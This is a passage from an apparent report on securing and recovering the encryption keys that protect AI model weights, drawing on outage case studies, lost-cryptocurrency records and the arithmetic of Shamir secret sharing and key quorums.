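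A legitimate emergency backup looks much like a theft, so monitoring that blocks unusual transfers may also block the backup. Limits on transfer speed are also an obstacle. If outbound traffic is capped at one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to send elsewhere, which is too slow if staff learn that the site is about to flood.

The standard's method for large transfers is to have people carry encrypted disks between sites. This works well if it happens routinely. The key has to reach the second site by a separate route, because a thief who took both the disk and the key would have the model.

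Thiergart and colleagues also require network links between SL5 facilities to be encrypted by two devices in series, each from a different supplier. If one device has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data, but traffic stops if either device fails. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with under nine hours for one device.

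These encryptors are fail-closed, so if they cannot encrypt, the link stops rather than carrying on without protection. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed how to add spare capacity to such encryptors after the June update. An encryptor failure would normally cause only an outage. It is more serious if an enclave's staff need the link to reach a key service or an approver at another site, because a link failure then also stops them from using the key.

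### Suspending staff quickly

A company that suspects an employee of stealing wants to cut off their access within minutes. The SL5 standard's insider-threat programme therefore includes suspending access when warning signs appear, which means acting before anyone has proved wrongdoing. This is reasonable because a thief could copy a key during the investigation.

The burden falls mostly on custodians of the weights, whom the company can least spare. Under the standard, monitoring gets stricter with each tier of access and is strictest for custodians. Even if they are no more likely than others to misbehave, closer monitoring will probably raise more false alarms about them. Custodians are also few, and the standard requires two authorised people in the protected areas at all times. A developer with three suitable custodians could therefore lose entry if it suspended one while another was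 ill.

A mistaken suspension is easy to reverse in an approval workflow, but with split keys that depends on what the company does to the employee's equipment. If the security team remotely wipes a laptop or smart card that holds the only copy of a share, clearing the employee will not restore the share. A dismissed employee who knows a PIN may refuse to reveal it or forget it during a long dispute.

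A developer can reduce this risk by revoking a suspect's ability to use a share without destroying the share itself. It can disable the suspect's account at once to stop them, and keep the device intact in a locked bag until the remaining holders have created a new set of shares. The automated system that suspends people could also check how many working shares would remain. If too few would remain, it should still suspend the suspect, but immediately alert the people responsible for recovery.

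Someone outside the company might try to exploit fast suspension by planting false evidence against a key holder. An investigation of one team could also remove several holders on the same day. This is more likely if all the holders come from one department because managers know and trust the people there.

### When recovery depends on the failed system

Even if each protection has a sound recovery procedure, the whole arrangement may still fail through circular dependence, where a recovery procedure needs something that has stopped working. For example, a password manager may require a code from a phone whose password is stored in the manager. Large organisations can create the same loop with many more parts, and usually no single person has seen all of them.

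Facebook ran into a loop of this kind on October 4, 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, the company traced the failure to maintenance that disconnected its data centres worldwide. Facebook's servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, to keep users away from faulty servers. All of them lost contact at once, so they all withdrew.

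According to Facebook (2021), the DNS servers were still running but nobody could reach them, and many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate relied on DNS. Both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them, and the routers were hard to modify even for people standing next to them. Employees elsewhere could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

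According to ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis*, the services were unavailable for more than seven hours. This was an outage rather than a lockout, because the company still had its data and keys, and the engineers got in. NIST recommends at least two DNS servers, typically in different places, but extra servers would not have prevented this outage because Facebook's many servers all depended on the same internal network.

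In the second case, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update on July 19, 2024, that made Windows computers crash as they started. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers. The usual repair was to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. On many machines, people first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption.

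BitLocker normally gets its key from a security chip automatically, but it requires the recovery key when a computer starts in an unusual way. This stops a thief from using the restricted mode to read a stolen laptop's disk. Companies often store the recovery keys in a central directory. When the directory's own servers had crashed, administrators had to repair them before they could look up the keys for other computers, and an encrypted directory server might need a recovery key itself.

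For organisations that could still reach their recovery keys, this was a temporary outage, though fixing it was laborious because staff often had to visit each computer. If no copy of a key survived, reinstalling Windows would make the computer usable again but would not recover the data on its disk. It isn't clear how many computers had no surviving key.

In the third case, the loss was permanent. *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* (Gutmann, 2009) relayed a German news report about the country's electronic health card. The HSM holding the project's root key failed. That key signed the certificates used to establish whether cards were genuine, and without it the project could no longer sign new certificates or revoke existing ones.

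The damage was small. Kelm (2009), replying on the same mailing list, wrote that the system was still a test environment and that, according to those running it, the loss affected only a few hundred test cards. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree on the main point. A project can replace a few hundred cards under a new root key, but replacing millions of cards in people's wallets would have been a much larger problem.

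Recovering from the loss of a root key can also require the lost key. As with code signing, devices may accept a new root key only if the old one has signed it. The health card project also needed its missing key to withdraw certificates that the key had signed.

Gutmann thought this was the first time a certificate authority outside private use had lost its root key in this way, and that such losses were much more common in private systems. This is only one expert's impression, but an AI developer's internal signing keys are part of a private system, where a loss would probably not make the news, so the shortage of published cases is not very reassuring.

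A developer can look for loops by listing everything each recovery procedure needs, then everything each of those items needs. Opening a safe may require a badge reader, which needs a login server, whose disk key is in the safe. Each path should end at something that works when every computer is off, such as a mechanical lock, a printed telephone list or a person who lives nearby. In an SL5 building, where wireless devices are forbidden and every entrance has interlocking doors with electronic checks, the developer would have particular reason to ask how staff would get in if the server behind those checks failed.

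A related NIST design principle requires engineers to eliminate circular dependencies of trust, so that a highly trusted component does not rely on a less trusted one. Engineers could apply the same ordering to recovery, so that recovering a root key never depends on anything that key protects. NIST control CP-13 covers alternative security mechanisms to use when the main one is unavailable. FedRAMP does not include it in any of its three classes, so a developer relying on those baselines would have to choose to add it.

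Every alternative way in is also a way in for thieves. Santosh Janardhan, the Facebook executive who wrote the company's account, acknowledged that its security had slowed the repair, but he judged better protection every day to be worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That reasoning is persuasive for Facebook, where the delay was a matter of hours. It does not carry over to the only key to a model's weights, because losing that key with no other way in would mean losing the model.

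## How keys have been lost in cryptocurrency and custody firms

Companies rarely announce losing an internal key. Cryptocurrency provides the largest public record of such losses, because the money stays visible on a public ledger after its owner can no longer spend it, and the owners often talk to journalists or go to court.

### Why nobody can restore a lost cryptocurrency key

Bitcoin has no central operator. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain, which shows how many coins each address holds. A wallet program generates a private key, then computes a public key from it and the address from the public key. To spend the coins at that address, the owner signs a transaction with the private key.

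Whoever knows the private key has complete control of the coins. A bank can check a customer's identity and issue a new password, and *A First Look at the Usability of Bitcoin Key Management* (Eskandari, Barrera and colleagues, 2015) points out that online services generally offer some such way back into an account. People who manage their own keys have no such option. They also cannot file a claim for lost coins, as NPR's *Bitcoin Losers* (2018) explains.

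Changing a cryptocurrency's ledger takes the agreement of a large share of its users. *Phoenix* (Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) reports only one such change in the history of Ethereum, the second major cryptocurrency network. Users reversed the apparent theft of 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's coin) from an investment fund called The DAO, but some refused to go along, and the network split in two.

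A bitcoin key is a signing key whose public half nobody can replace, much like a root key that a manufacturer has fixed in hardware. Many people avoid responsibility for keeping their keys safe by leaving their coins with an exchange or a professional custodian, which then holds the keys and can lose them.

### How much bitcoin is lost

In 2017 the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that between 2.78 and 3.79 million bitcoin were lost, or 17% to 23% of all those mined by then. According to Fortune (2017), the firm grouped coins by age and type of holder, assumed that newly mined coins were not lost, and used statistical sampling for some other groups. Most of the estimated losses were coins from 2009 and 2010 or coins held by long-term investors.

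Nygaard (2026) observes in *Lost Bitcoin* that most reports still quote Chainalysis's estimate of how many bitcoins have been lost. Crypto Asset Recovery notes that Chainalysis counted as lost the 1.1 million coins attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified creator. Those coins make up 29% of the estimate's upper figure, but it is not publicly known whether Nakamoto still has the keys. Fortune (2024) excluded those coins and counted just under 1.8 million in other long-dormant wallets.

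The newest figures, in CoinLab's *About 245,000 BTC Left 'Lost' Wallets Tracked Since 2018* (2026), show that more than 3.61 million bitcoins, or 17.9% of those mined, had not moved for at least ten years as of November 22, 2026. The number of lost coins may differ, because owners may still have the keys to some of these coins and may have lost the keys to others that moved more recently.

OneKey's *How Many Bitcoin Are Lost?* cites a much higher estimate from the research firm Cane Island, of over six million bitcoin lost by mid-2025. Only about 3.6 million have not moved for a decade, so more than two million of those counted as lost must have moved at least once in that time, which is possible but hard to check.

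Dormancy is weak evidence of loss because the ledger looks the same whether the owner has lost the key or is choosing not to spend. Unchained argues that coins unspent for more than five years are very likely lost for ever. An independent developer has since tested a similar idea, using a list the developer made in 2018 of 92,076 addresses that had sent nothing for at least six years and held about 2.53 million bitcoin in total. By November 2026, about 245,000 bitcoin, or 9.7% of the original total, had left 9,990 of those addresses.

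Most of the coins on the list have still not moved, which is consistent with heavy losses. But almost a third of the coins that did move left eight addresses within 11 hours on July 4, 2025, after more than 14 years of inactivity. An estimate made the day before that counted those coins as lost would have been too high by about 80,000 coins.

Some owners of early bitcoin seem to leave it untouched until they have a reason to move it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography. EconoTimes' *Separate Transfers Involve 3,400 Bitcoin From Early Block Rewards* (2026) reports that 3,400 bitcoin mined in 2009 and 2010 moved to 68 new addresses over the next two days. CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) reports that coins were moving from addresses that reveal the public key to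 ones that hide it. This suggests that the owners were careful and had kept their keys for 16 years.

Counting dormant coins also misses recent losses. If someone buys bitcoin and dies a month later without telling anyone the key, the coins won't enter the ten-year count until ten years after the purchase.

Researchers can prove a loss only in unusual cases. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (El Khatib and Legout, 2025) looked for addresses that somebody had made up, for example by spelling out words, without first generating a private key. El Khatib and Legout trained a classifier to select candidates from the 43 million addresses that had never sent coins, and checked each candidate by hand. They accepted only long patterns, because somebody could find a private key matching a short one by trial and error. At a million attempts a second, finding a key whose address matched an 11-character pattern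 would take almost 800,000 years.

One study found 7,905 bitcoin addresses that never had a key. They held 3,197.61 bitcoin, or 0.016% of the supply. Three of the addresses held more than 99% of that amount, and people had sent coins to those three on purpose, mostly to create new tokens. So even the losses that can be proved did not come from someone losing a key.

Glassnode calculates a lower bound from coins with strong evidence of loss and an upper bound from all long-dormant coins. One to four million lost bitcoin is a reasonable range, and the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

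A lost Bitcoin key may not be lost for ever. Bitcoin signatures rely on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December might one day let someone, not necessarily the owner, compute the private key for an old address whose public key is visible.

### Losses by cause

The best-documented cases differ in what went wrong and in how much was at stake when it did.

| Cause | Case | Amount | Value at the time |
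|---|---|---|---|
| Device that locks for good after wrong passwords | Stefan Thomas, 2011 | 7,002 bitcoin | About $140,000 |
| Discarded hardware | James Howells, 2013 | About 8,000 bitcoin | About $1 million |
| Death of the only key holder, as first reported | QuadrigaCX, 2018 | Several currencies | C$180 million, as claimed |
| Key shares without a usable backup | StakeHound, 2021 | 38,178 ether | About $75 million |
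| Custodian cut off from an old wallet | Prime Trust, 2021 | Mainly ether | About $76 million spent on replacements |
| Faulty code | Parity, 2017 | 513,774 ether | Over $150 million |

*Wired* reported in 2011 that Stefan Thomas, a programmer, had kept three copies of his bitcoin wallet, accidentally erased two and forgotten the password to the third. That copy is on an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive that permanently locks its contents after ten wrong passwords. Thomas had used eight of his ten attempts by January 2021, when *The New York Times* valued the bitcoin at about $220 million.

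Three copies would normally be sensible, but these failed because Thomas could erase two of them by mistake and relied on his memory for the third. In 2023 the recovery company Unciphered said it could get round the limit on password attempts on this model of drive, but Thomas had already promised the job to other teams. In November 2026 Nygaard still listed the drive as having two attempts left.

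In 2013 James Howells, of Newport, Wales, mistakenly threw away a hard drive containing the only copy of the key to his bitcoin. The drive went to the city's landfill. He spent more than a decade asking the council to let him dig for it, and then sued. In January 2025 the High Court dismissed his claim, by then worth about £600 million, because it had no realistic prospect of success. The council successfully argued that it owned whatever people had left at the landfill.

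Howells could not get to the drive, though it may still be readable and he had not forgotten anything. The drive was worth far less to him when he discarded it than when he sued, which is probably typical. Fortune points out that many people did not bother to safeguard their keys in bitcoin's early days because it was nearly worthless.

Gerald Cotten ran QuadrigaCX, one of Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, until he died in India in December 2018. The company told a court that most of its customers' coins were in offline wallets and that only Cotten had known how to open them. Journalists around the world reported that the coins were lost because no one else knew his password.

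The court-appointed monitor, Ernst & Young, then found that the main offline wallets had been almost empty since April 2018. In 2020 the Ontario Securities Commission concluded that Cotten had committed fraud by crediting himself with fictitious money on his own exchange, trading it with customers and using new deposits to pay withdrawals. The commission estimated that clients lost at least C$169 million, about C$115 million of it through this trading.

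QuadrigaCX also had a smaller, more genuine lockout in February 2019, after Cotten's death, when it accidentally sent about 103 bitcoin, worth roughly C$470,000, to offline wallets that its remaining staff could not open. Somebody moved the bitcoin in December 2022, so at least one person apparently had the keys. QuadrigaCX is therefore a poor example of the losses a death can cause, but it shows how easily a claim of key loss can hide a theft.

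StakeHound held customers' ether and locked it up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. It hired Fireblocks, which sells key-management software, to help protect the keys needed to withdraw the ether. According to StakeHound, each key was split into four shares, and any three were enough to use it. Fireblocks was responsible for two of the shares, by the same account, so losing both would make the key unusable.

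In June 2021 StakeHound sued Fireblocks in the Tel Aviv District Court. It alleged that a Fireblocks employee had worked with the keys in an unsuitable environment and failed to back them up, and that the keys had then been deleted. Fireblocks replied that StakeHound had generated the keys, kept them outside the Fireblocks platform, and not stored a backup with an outside company as Fireblocks had advised.

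These are the two parties' claims, not a court's findings. The parties disagree about who was responsible for the backup but agree that no usable one existed. A lawsuit can settle who pays for the loss, but it cannot recover the key. Splitting the key was supposed to prevent theft without relying on any one person, but it seems to have let each company assume that the other had a backup.

Prime Trust was a custodian in Nevada that held money and cryptocurrency for other companies. It had moved to a new wallet system, but in 2021 it began giving some customers deposit addresses that belonged to an old wallet. Deposits arrived normally, because sending coins to an address doesn't require its private key. In December 2021 a customer asked for a large withdrawal, and Prime Trust discovered that it could no longer open the old wallet.

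After losing access to a wallet, Prime Trust spent about $76 million, much of it customers' money, on ether to cover withdrawals. By June 2023 it owed customers about $85.7 million in ordinary currency and had about $2.9 million, according to Nevada's financial regulator, which asked a court to put the company into receivership. The lost wallet was not the only cause of the company's collapse, but the loss affected customers who had never used that wallet.

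Nobody lost a key in the Parity case. Parity's wallets required several owners to approve each payment, and to save space they all relied on one shared piece of code on the Ethereum blockchain. In July 2017 a thief exploited a bug to take about $30 million from three wallets, and Parity published a corrected version of the code the next day.

The corrected version had a different flaw. Parity had not assigned an owner to the shared code, so in November a user was able to claim ownership of it and delete it, apparently by accident. This froze 587 wallets. Their owners still had all their private keys, but the code that checked signatures and released the money no longer existed.

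Parity's supporters proposed changing Ethereum's rules to restore the code. Users had made a comparable change for The DAO, but they did not agree to this one, and the ether stayed frozen. Homoliak and Perešíni (2024), in *SoK*, report that the wallet's multiple-signature feature was disabled as a result of the two bugs.

The six cases have few technical details in common, but in several of them multiple safeguards shared a weak point. Thomas's three copies all depended on his care with his files. StakeHound had four shares, but the division of responsibility was unclear. Parity's users had several signers, but all relied on a single piece of code.

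### Loss compared with theft

People have probably lost many more bitcoins than thieves have taken from any single victim. In 2014 Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, said that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet, leaving about 650,000 unaccounted for. Even the lower Chainalysis estimate of lost coins is more than four times that number.

Comparing losses with thefts in dollars can mislead. Vault12, a company that sells wallet backups, quotes a 2018 line from *The Wall Street Journal* that compares $20 billion of lost bitcoin with $1.1 billion stolen that year. The $20 billion covers nine years of losses at 2018 prices, while the $1.1 billion covers about six months of thefts.

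Losses from lost keys seem much smaller than thefts when the coins are valued at the time of the loss. About 2.22 million bitcoin have not moved for more than 15 years, or since before late November 2011. The highest price until then was about $32, in June 2011, so all those coins were worth at most about $71 million. Some owners must have lost their keys later, when the coins were worth more, but Chainalysis put thefts across all cryptocurrencies at about $3.4 billion in 2025 alone.

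Theft therefore looks like a much larger problem than lost keys, measured by what the assets were worth at the time. Lost bitcoin is worth so much today mostly because its price rose after people had been careless with it when it was cheap. Institutions have also had large losses, as StakeHound and Parity show, but each was much smaller than the roughly $1.5 billion that thieves took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

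Thieves go after cryptocurrency because they can spend it at once, whereas stolen model weights are harder to sell and need expensive chips to run. The ratio of loss to theft could therefore be quite different for AI developers, so they should not neglect key loss.

### What carries over to an AI developer

These records show the causes and rough size of losses, but they don't provide a failure rate for well-run institutions. Calculating one would require knowing how many institutions held important keys, how long they held them, and how many lost one. Nobody publishes the number of institutions or how long they held keys, and counts of losses omit firms that didn't disclose them. Many of the lost coins also belonged to hobbyists, whose habits are weak evidence of how a company with a security department handles keys.

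An AI developer has several advantages over a bitcoin owner. Its staff can share responsibility for a key, and a court can order a former employee to return a device or reveal a password. It also controls its own machines, so it can often configure them to trust a new signing key, which no bitcoin owner can do with the ledger. A company policy of keeping old drives for a year would probably have allowed Howells to recover his coins.

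Those advantages help much less with a key that decrypts weights. A court cannot make a dead key holder hand over the key, and a developer that owns the disks still cannot read the encrypted files on them without it. The developer can at least train a similar model, whereas a bitcoin owner cannot recreate lost coins.

An AI developer could make almost the same mistake as Prime Trust. Software can encrypt new backups of model weights with a public key even if nobody still has the private key needed to read them. The backups would run on schedule and the monitoring system would report success, perhaps for years, until someone tried to restore one.

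A failure like Parity's could also lock an AI developer out of its weights. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights at three sites, and all three use the same program to check approvals and release keys. A bad update to that program could stop every site from releasing keys, even if all the keys were intact and all the key holders were available. The developer could usually reinstall an older version, which Parity's users could not do, unless reinstalling it required approval from the broken program.

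Early bitcoin owners neglected coins that were cheap at the time, and an AI developer's staff could easily neglect the keys to retired models in the same way.

If an AI developer reports that it cannot decrypt the logs from the week of an accident, regulators and auditors may be unable to tell whether it lost the key, destroyed it or still has it. In the QuadrigaCX case, Ernst & Young could at least inspect the exchange's wallets on a public ledger, but an AI developer's encrypted logs leave no comparable trail. An investigator would need independent records of who held the key and when someone last used it.

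## Choosing how many people hold a key and how many must agree

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) announced that it could not count the votes in its election. Members had spent a month voting to fill seven posts, as heise online's *WTF* reports. The voting system, Helios, encrypts ballots so that only a group of trustees acting together can decrypt the result. All three of the IACR's trustees had to take part, and one had lost his private key.

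The IACR called the loss an honest mistake, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It had required all three trustees to take part in decryption so that no two could collude to learn the result or read individual votes. It immediately started a new election in which any two trustees could decrypt the result, and introduced a set procedure for managing the keys. The trustee who had lost his key resigned.

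In a k-of-n quorum, any k of the n holders can use the key. The IACR moved from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3, which still works if one key is lost but lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Commenters on Schneier's post pointed this out, and one of them proposed 3-of-5, which stops any two trustees from colluding and still works if two keys are lost.

Unanimity also gives every holder a veto. A trustee who expected to dislike the result could delete their key, report an accident and force a new vote, and it would be very hard to prove that the deletion was deliberate. Nothing suggests that this happened at the IACR. Any n − k + 1 holders can block a k-of-n key, so one holder can block a 3-of-3 key, while blocking a 3-of-5 key takes three. If an AI developer splits its key for approving retraining 3-of-3, any one holder can block retraining, at least until someone sets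 the machines to trust a new key.

Helios's method is simple. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira note in *REACTIVE* that a dozen lines of Python can generate the keys, so a knowledgeable trustee can check the program on the day. But they also call the method even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one trustee's key prevents the count.

Suppose three trustees each hold one key, and all three keys are required. To let any two of them act, they can sit around a table and each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then holds two keys, and any two people together hold all three. This method becomes clumsy for larger groups. Letting any three of five people act would take ten keys, with each person holding six.

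### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that gives each holder a single share, whatever the quorum. For a 2-of-n rule, it works because two points determine a line but one point does not. Whoever splits the key treats it as a number, picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each holder a different point on the line.

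Suppose the key is 7 and the quorum is 2-of-3. All the sums use remainders after division by 11, so the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again. With a random slope of 3, the shares are:

- **Holder 1:** 7 + 3 = 10
- **Holder 2:** 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- **Holder 3:** 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

If holder 1 loses their share, holders 2 and 3 can still recover the key. Their numbers are one step apart on the line and differ by 3, so the slope is 3. Going back two steps from holder 2's number gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is the same as 7 when counting in elevens.

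As with the simpler two-share split, one share alone reveals nothing about the key. Holder 2 knows only that the line has the value 2 at position 2, and for each of the eleven possible keys, exactly one slope gives a line through that point. For example, a key of 0 needs a slope of 1, and a key of 1 needs a slope of 6.

A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general, a quorum of k uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems replace 11 with a prime larger than any possible key, which makes each share about as long as the key.

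A quorum can create a share for a new holder without changing anyone else's, because the curve has plenty of unused points, but it cannot cancel the share of someone who leaves. The remaining holders have to split the key again along a new random curve and destroy their old shares, so that too few old shares remain for the departed holder to rebuild the key.

The basic scheme does not detect false shares either. If holder 3 submitted 6 instead of 5, the calculation would give a key of 5. The check value in the developer's key inventory would show that this key was wrong, but with only two shares the developer could not tell which one was false.

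### Using a key without reassembling it

Shamir's scheme protects a key in storage. When the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and someone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it without the quorum from then on. The computer that first split the key poses the same risk.

Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting each holder do part of the calculation and send in only the result. It works well for public-key methods that raise a number to the power of the private key. In the example above, the key equals three times holder 2's share minus twice holder 3's share, since 6 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Each holder can therefore raise the number to the power of their own part separately, and the results can then be combined.

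Suppose the keyholders need to raise 2 to the power of the key, this time taking remainders after division by 23. Powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps, so shares that are remainders after division by 11 still work. The key is 7, so the answer should be the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13.

Holder 2 computes 2² = 4, and holder 3 computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Whoever combines the results cubes the 4 to get 64, which leaves 18, and squares the 9 to get 81, which leaves 12. Dividing 18 by 12 gives 13, because 13 × 12 = 156, which also leaves 18. This is the right answer, and the holders get it without anyone computing the key, 7.

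Anyone could work back from holder 2's result to the share with numbers this small. Doing so with numbers of realistic size has been considered infeasible, but that assumption may not hold for every method after the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Shamir's stored shares do not depend on the assumption.

The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. In a typical protocol, each holder picks a secret number and a random curve, sends every other holder a point on the curve, and adds up the points received. The joint key is the sum of the secret numbers, which nobody calculates.

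Benaloh and colleagues point out that this takes several rounds of private messages and far more code, which even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing during a key ceremony. They found that one published protocol was insecure when most trustees were dishonest. In their example, using the key was supposed to require all three trustees, but two of them could arrange for one to know the whole key. The election system Belenios cites that protocol but adds a proof, which Benaloh and colleagues show is enough to make it secure.

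Threshold decryption suits a wrapping key with public and private halves, but not the data keys that the wrapping key encrypts, because the accelerator that decrypts the weights needs a whole data key. The holders could recover the data key without exposing the wrapping key, but the developer would still have to protect the accelerator.

### The odds of loss and theft

Suppose each share has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being copied by a thief, independently of the other shares. Under 3-of-3, the key survives only if all three shares do. The probability of that is 0.99³, or 97.03%, so the chance of losing the key is 2.97%, almost three times that of a single key. The chance that a thief copies all three shares, as they must to get the key, is 0.01³, or one in a million.

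Under 2-of-3, the owner loses the key only if at least two shares are lost. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A thief also needs at least two shares, so the chance of theft is the same. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

| Quorum | Fewest holders who can use the key | Fewest who can block it | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
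| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.000005% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 makes loss about 100 times as likely and theft about 1/300 as likely. Because theft was already rare, requiring all three keys lowers the expected damage only if a theft would do more than 99 times as much damage as a loss. Compared with 3-of-5, a theft would have to do more than about 3,350 times as much damage as a loss for 3-of-3 to be better.

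A factor of 99 is plausible. The IACR could repeat its election in a month, but it could not make exposed ballots secret again. Someone who thinks stolen model weights could cause a catastrophe might accept the same factor for a weight key. The factor would fall to 19 if the holders were less careful and each share had a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen.

Even so, a developer that can find five equally reliable holders has little reason to choose 3-of-3. On these figures, 4-of-5 is about 30 times less likely to lose the key and about 20 times less likely to let a thief use it, so it is better however the developer weighs the two risks.

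### One event that destroys every share

These probabilities are this small only if shares are lost independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of an event that destroys every share, such as a faulty update to the one model of smart card that all the holders use. The chance of loss under 3-of-5 rises about a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.101%. Under 2-of-3 it rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, and under 3-of-3 it hardly changes because it was already much higher.

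Without this event, 3-of-5 is 30 times less likely than 2-of-3 to lose the key, but including it reduces that advantage to only about 22%. Adding more holders would barely help, since no quorum can bring the risk below 0.1%. A developer in this position would do better to give some holders a different device or keep a share on paper in another city.

A single cause can also expose every share. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees typically all run the same software, often from a single source, so a malicious version could leak all their keys at once. Eyal mentions correlated failures, such as two keys kept in the same place or two employees who defect together, but does not model them.

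### Choosing a quorum from estimated risks

Eyal's model, which classes each key as safe, lost, leaked or stolen, can compare every possible rule for which keys suffice, not only quorums. Three keys allow 18 rules, including some that treat the keys unequally, such as "key 1, or keys 2 and 3 together". Eyal calculated the failure rate of each and found that 2-of-3 is best across a wide range of realistic conditions, roughly where loss and leakage are similarly likely. Letting any one key suffice is best when loss is much more likely than leakage, and requiring all three is best when leakage is much more likely than loss.

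The results are different when a thief takes the only copy of a share, because the owner loses that share and the thief gains it. If this were the only danger and each share had a 1% chance of being stolen, the best rule would fail 1% of the time with one share, 0.03% with three and 0.001% with five. Going from one share to two, or from three to four, would not reduce the risk.

With four keys and some risk of this kind, Eyal often found it best to require either one particular key plus any other, or the remaining three together. This amounts to giving one holder two votes and requiring three votes out of five. A developer could do this with Shamir's scheme by splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can recover it, and giving one person two shares.

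Large groups usually include some less careful people, but they can still be safer than small ones. Eyal found that, with a 1% chance of theft per key, seven keys with a 3% chance of loss each were about ten times safer than three keys with a 1% chance of loss each. This again assumes that faults are independent.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat the choice as minimising an expected loss. They write the quorum as a fraction, τ = k/n. If p is the chance that the owner has enough shares, q the chance that an attacker does, and V the value of the bitcoin, the expected loss is

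V × p × q / 2 + V × (1 − p).

The division by two reflects an assumption that when both can spend the coins, each has an even chance of getting there first. Both p and q fall as τ rises. For a convenient choice of curves, p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, the best fraction is

τ = √((b − a) / (ab)),

where a and b measure how quickly the owner and the attacker lose access as the quorum rises. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the result is 0.77, close to 3-of-4 or 4-of-5.

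Ray and Saraswathi conclude that the better an owner protects the shares from thieves, the higher the quorum should be, but that seems to depend on the curves they chose. Suppose there are five independent shares, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft, and that loss and theft are equally harmful. The best quorum is then three. If better safes cut the chance of theft to 0.01% per share, the best quorum falls to two, because the lower risk of theft lets the owner guard more against loss. The same arithmetic does support their related result that the quorum should rise when shares become harder to lose.

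They also treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent in their model because the fractions are the same, though they acknowledge that this is a simplification. The number of holders matters too. If each share has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, the key has a 0.03% chance of loss and the same chance of theft under 2-of-3, compared with 0.002% for loss and 0.000015% for theft under 4-of-6.

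For long-lived keys, a more useful finding is that the quorum should usually fall over time, because the owner gradually loses access as shares go missing unnoticed. An owner might require three of five shares at first and two after a set date. If attackers gain access much faster than the owner loses it, the quorum should rise instead.

Bitcoin can enforce a dated change of this kind through its ledger. An AI developer would need an HSM or key service with a tamper-proof clock. Shamir's scheme cannot do it alone, because two shares from a 3-of-5 split cannot reconstruct the key, however much time passes.

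### Why no rule is best in every situation

Mouallem and Eyal prove that when messages may take any length of time to arrive, no rule is at least as good as all the others in every situation. Choosing a rule therefore requires estimating the risks.

In their proof, a credential is anything someone can use to prove who they are, such as a key or a share. A scenario specifies which credentials the owner and the attacker each have. A mechanism is any procedure for deciding which of them is the owner, and it succeeds in a scenario if it decides correctly no matter what the attacker does or how late messages arrive. One mechanism dominates another if it succeeds in every scenario where the other does.

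Mouallem and Eyal first show that elaborate procedures add no security in this setting. For any mechanism, even one that uses follow-up questions or random choices, some fixed rule dominates it. That rule depends only on which credentials someone presents, and presenting more never counts against them. All k-of-n quorums are rules of this type.

They then show that no such rule dominates a different one, apart from the trivial rules that accept everybody or nobody. For example, 2-of-3 succeeds and 3-of-3 fails if the owner has two shares left and the attacker has none, but the reverse is true if the owner has all three and the attacker has copied two. The same argument works for any two different rules, using a set of credentials that one accepts and the other rejects.

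Each of three shares can be in four states, so there are 64 scenarios. The 2-of-3 rule succeeds in 16 of them and 3-of-3 in only seven. These counts alone don't show which rule is better, because some scenarios are far more likely than others. Mouallem and Eyal point out that anyone who designs a mechanism is estimating those likelihoods, knowingly or not.

### Adding a key that is easy to lose

Mouallem and Eyal found that unreliable credentials, which people tend to dismiss in favour of a few well-kept keys, can help a great deal if the quorum rule treats them differently from the rest. They start with a wallet that requires two good keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leakage, and fails 2% of the time. They then add passwords that the owner has memorised but not written down, each with a 30% chance of being forgotten and no chance of leaking. Either both keys together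 or any one password opens the wallet.

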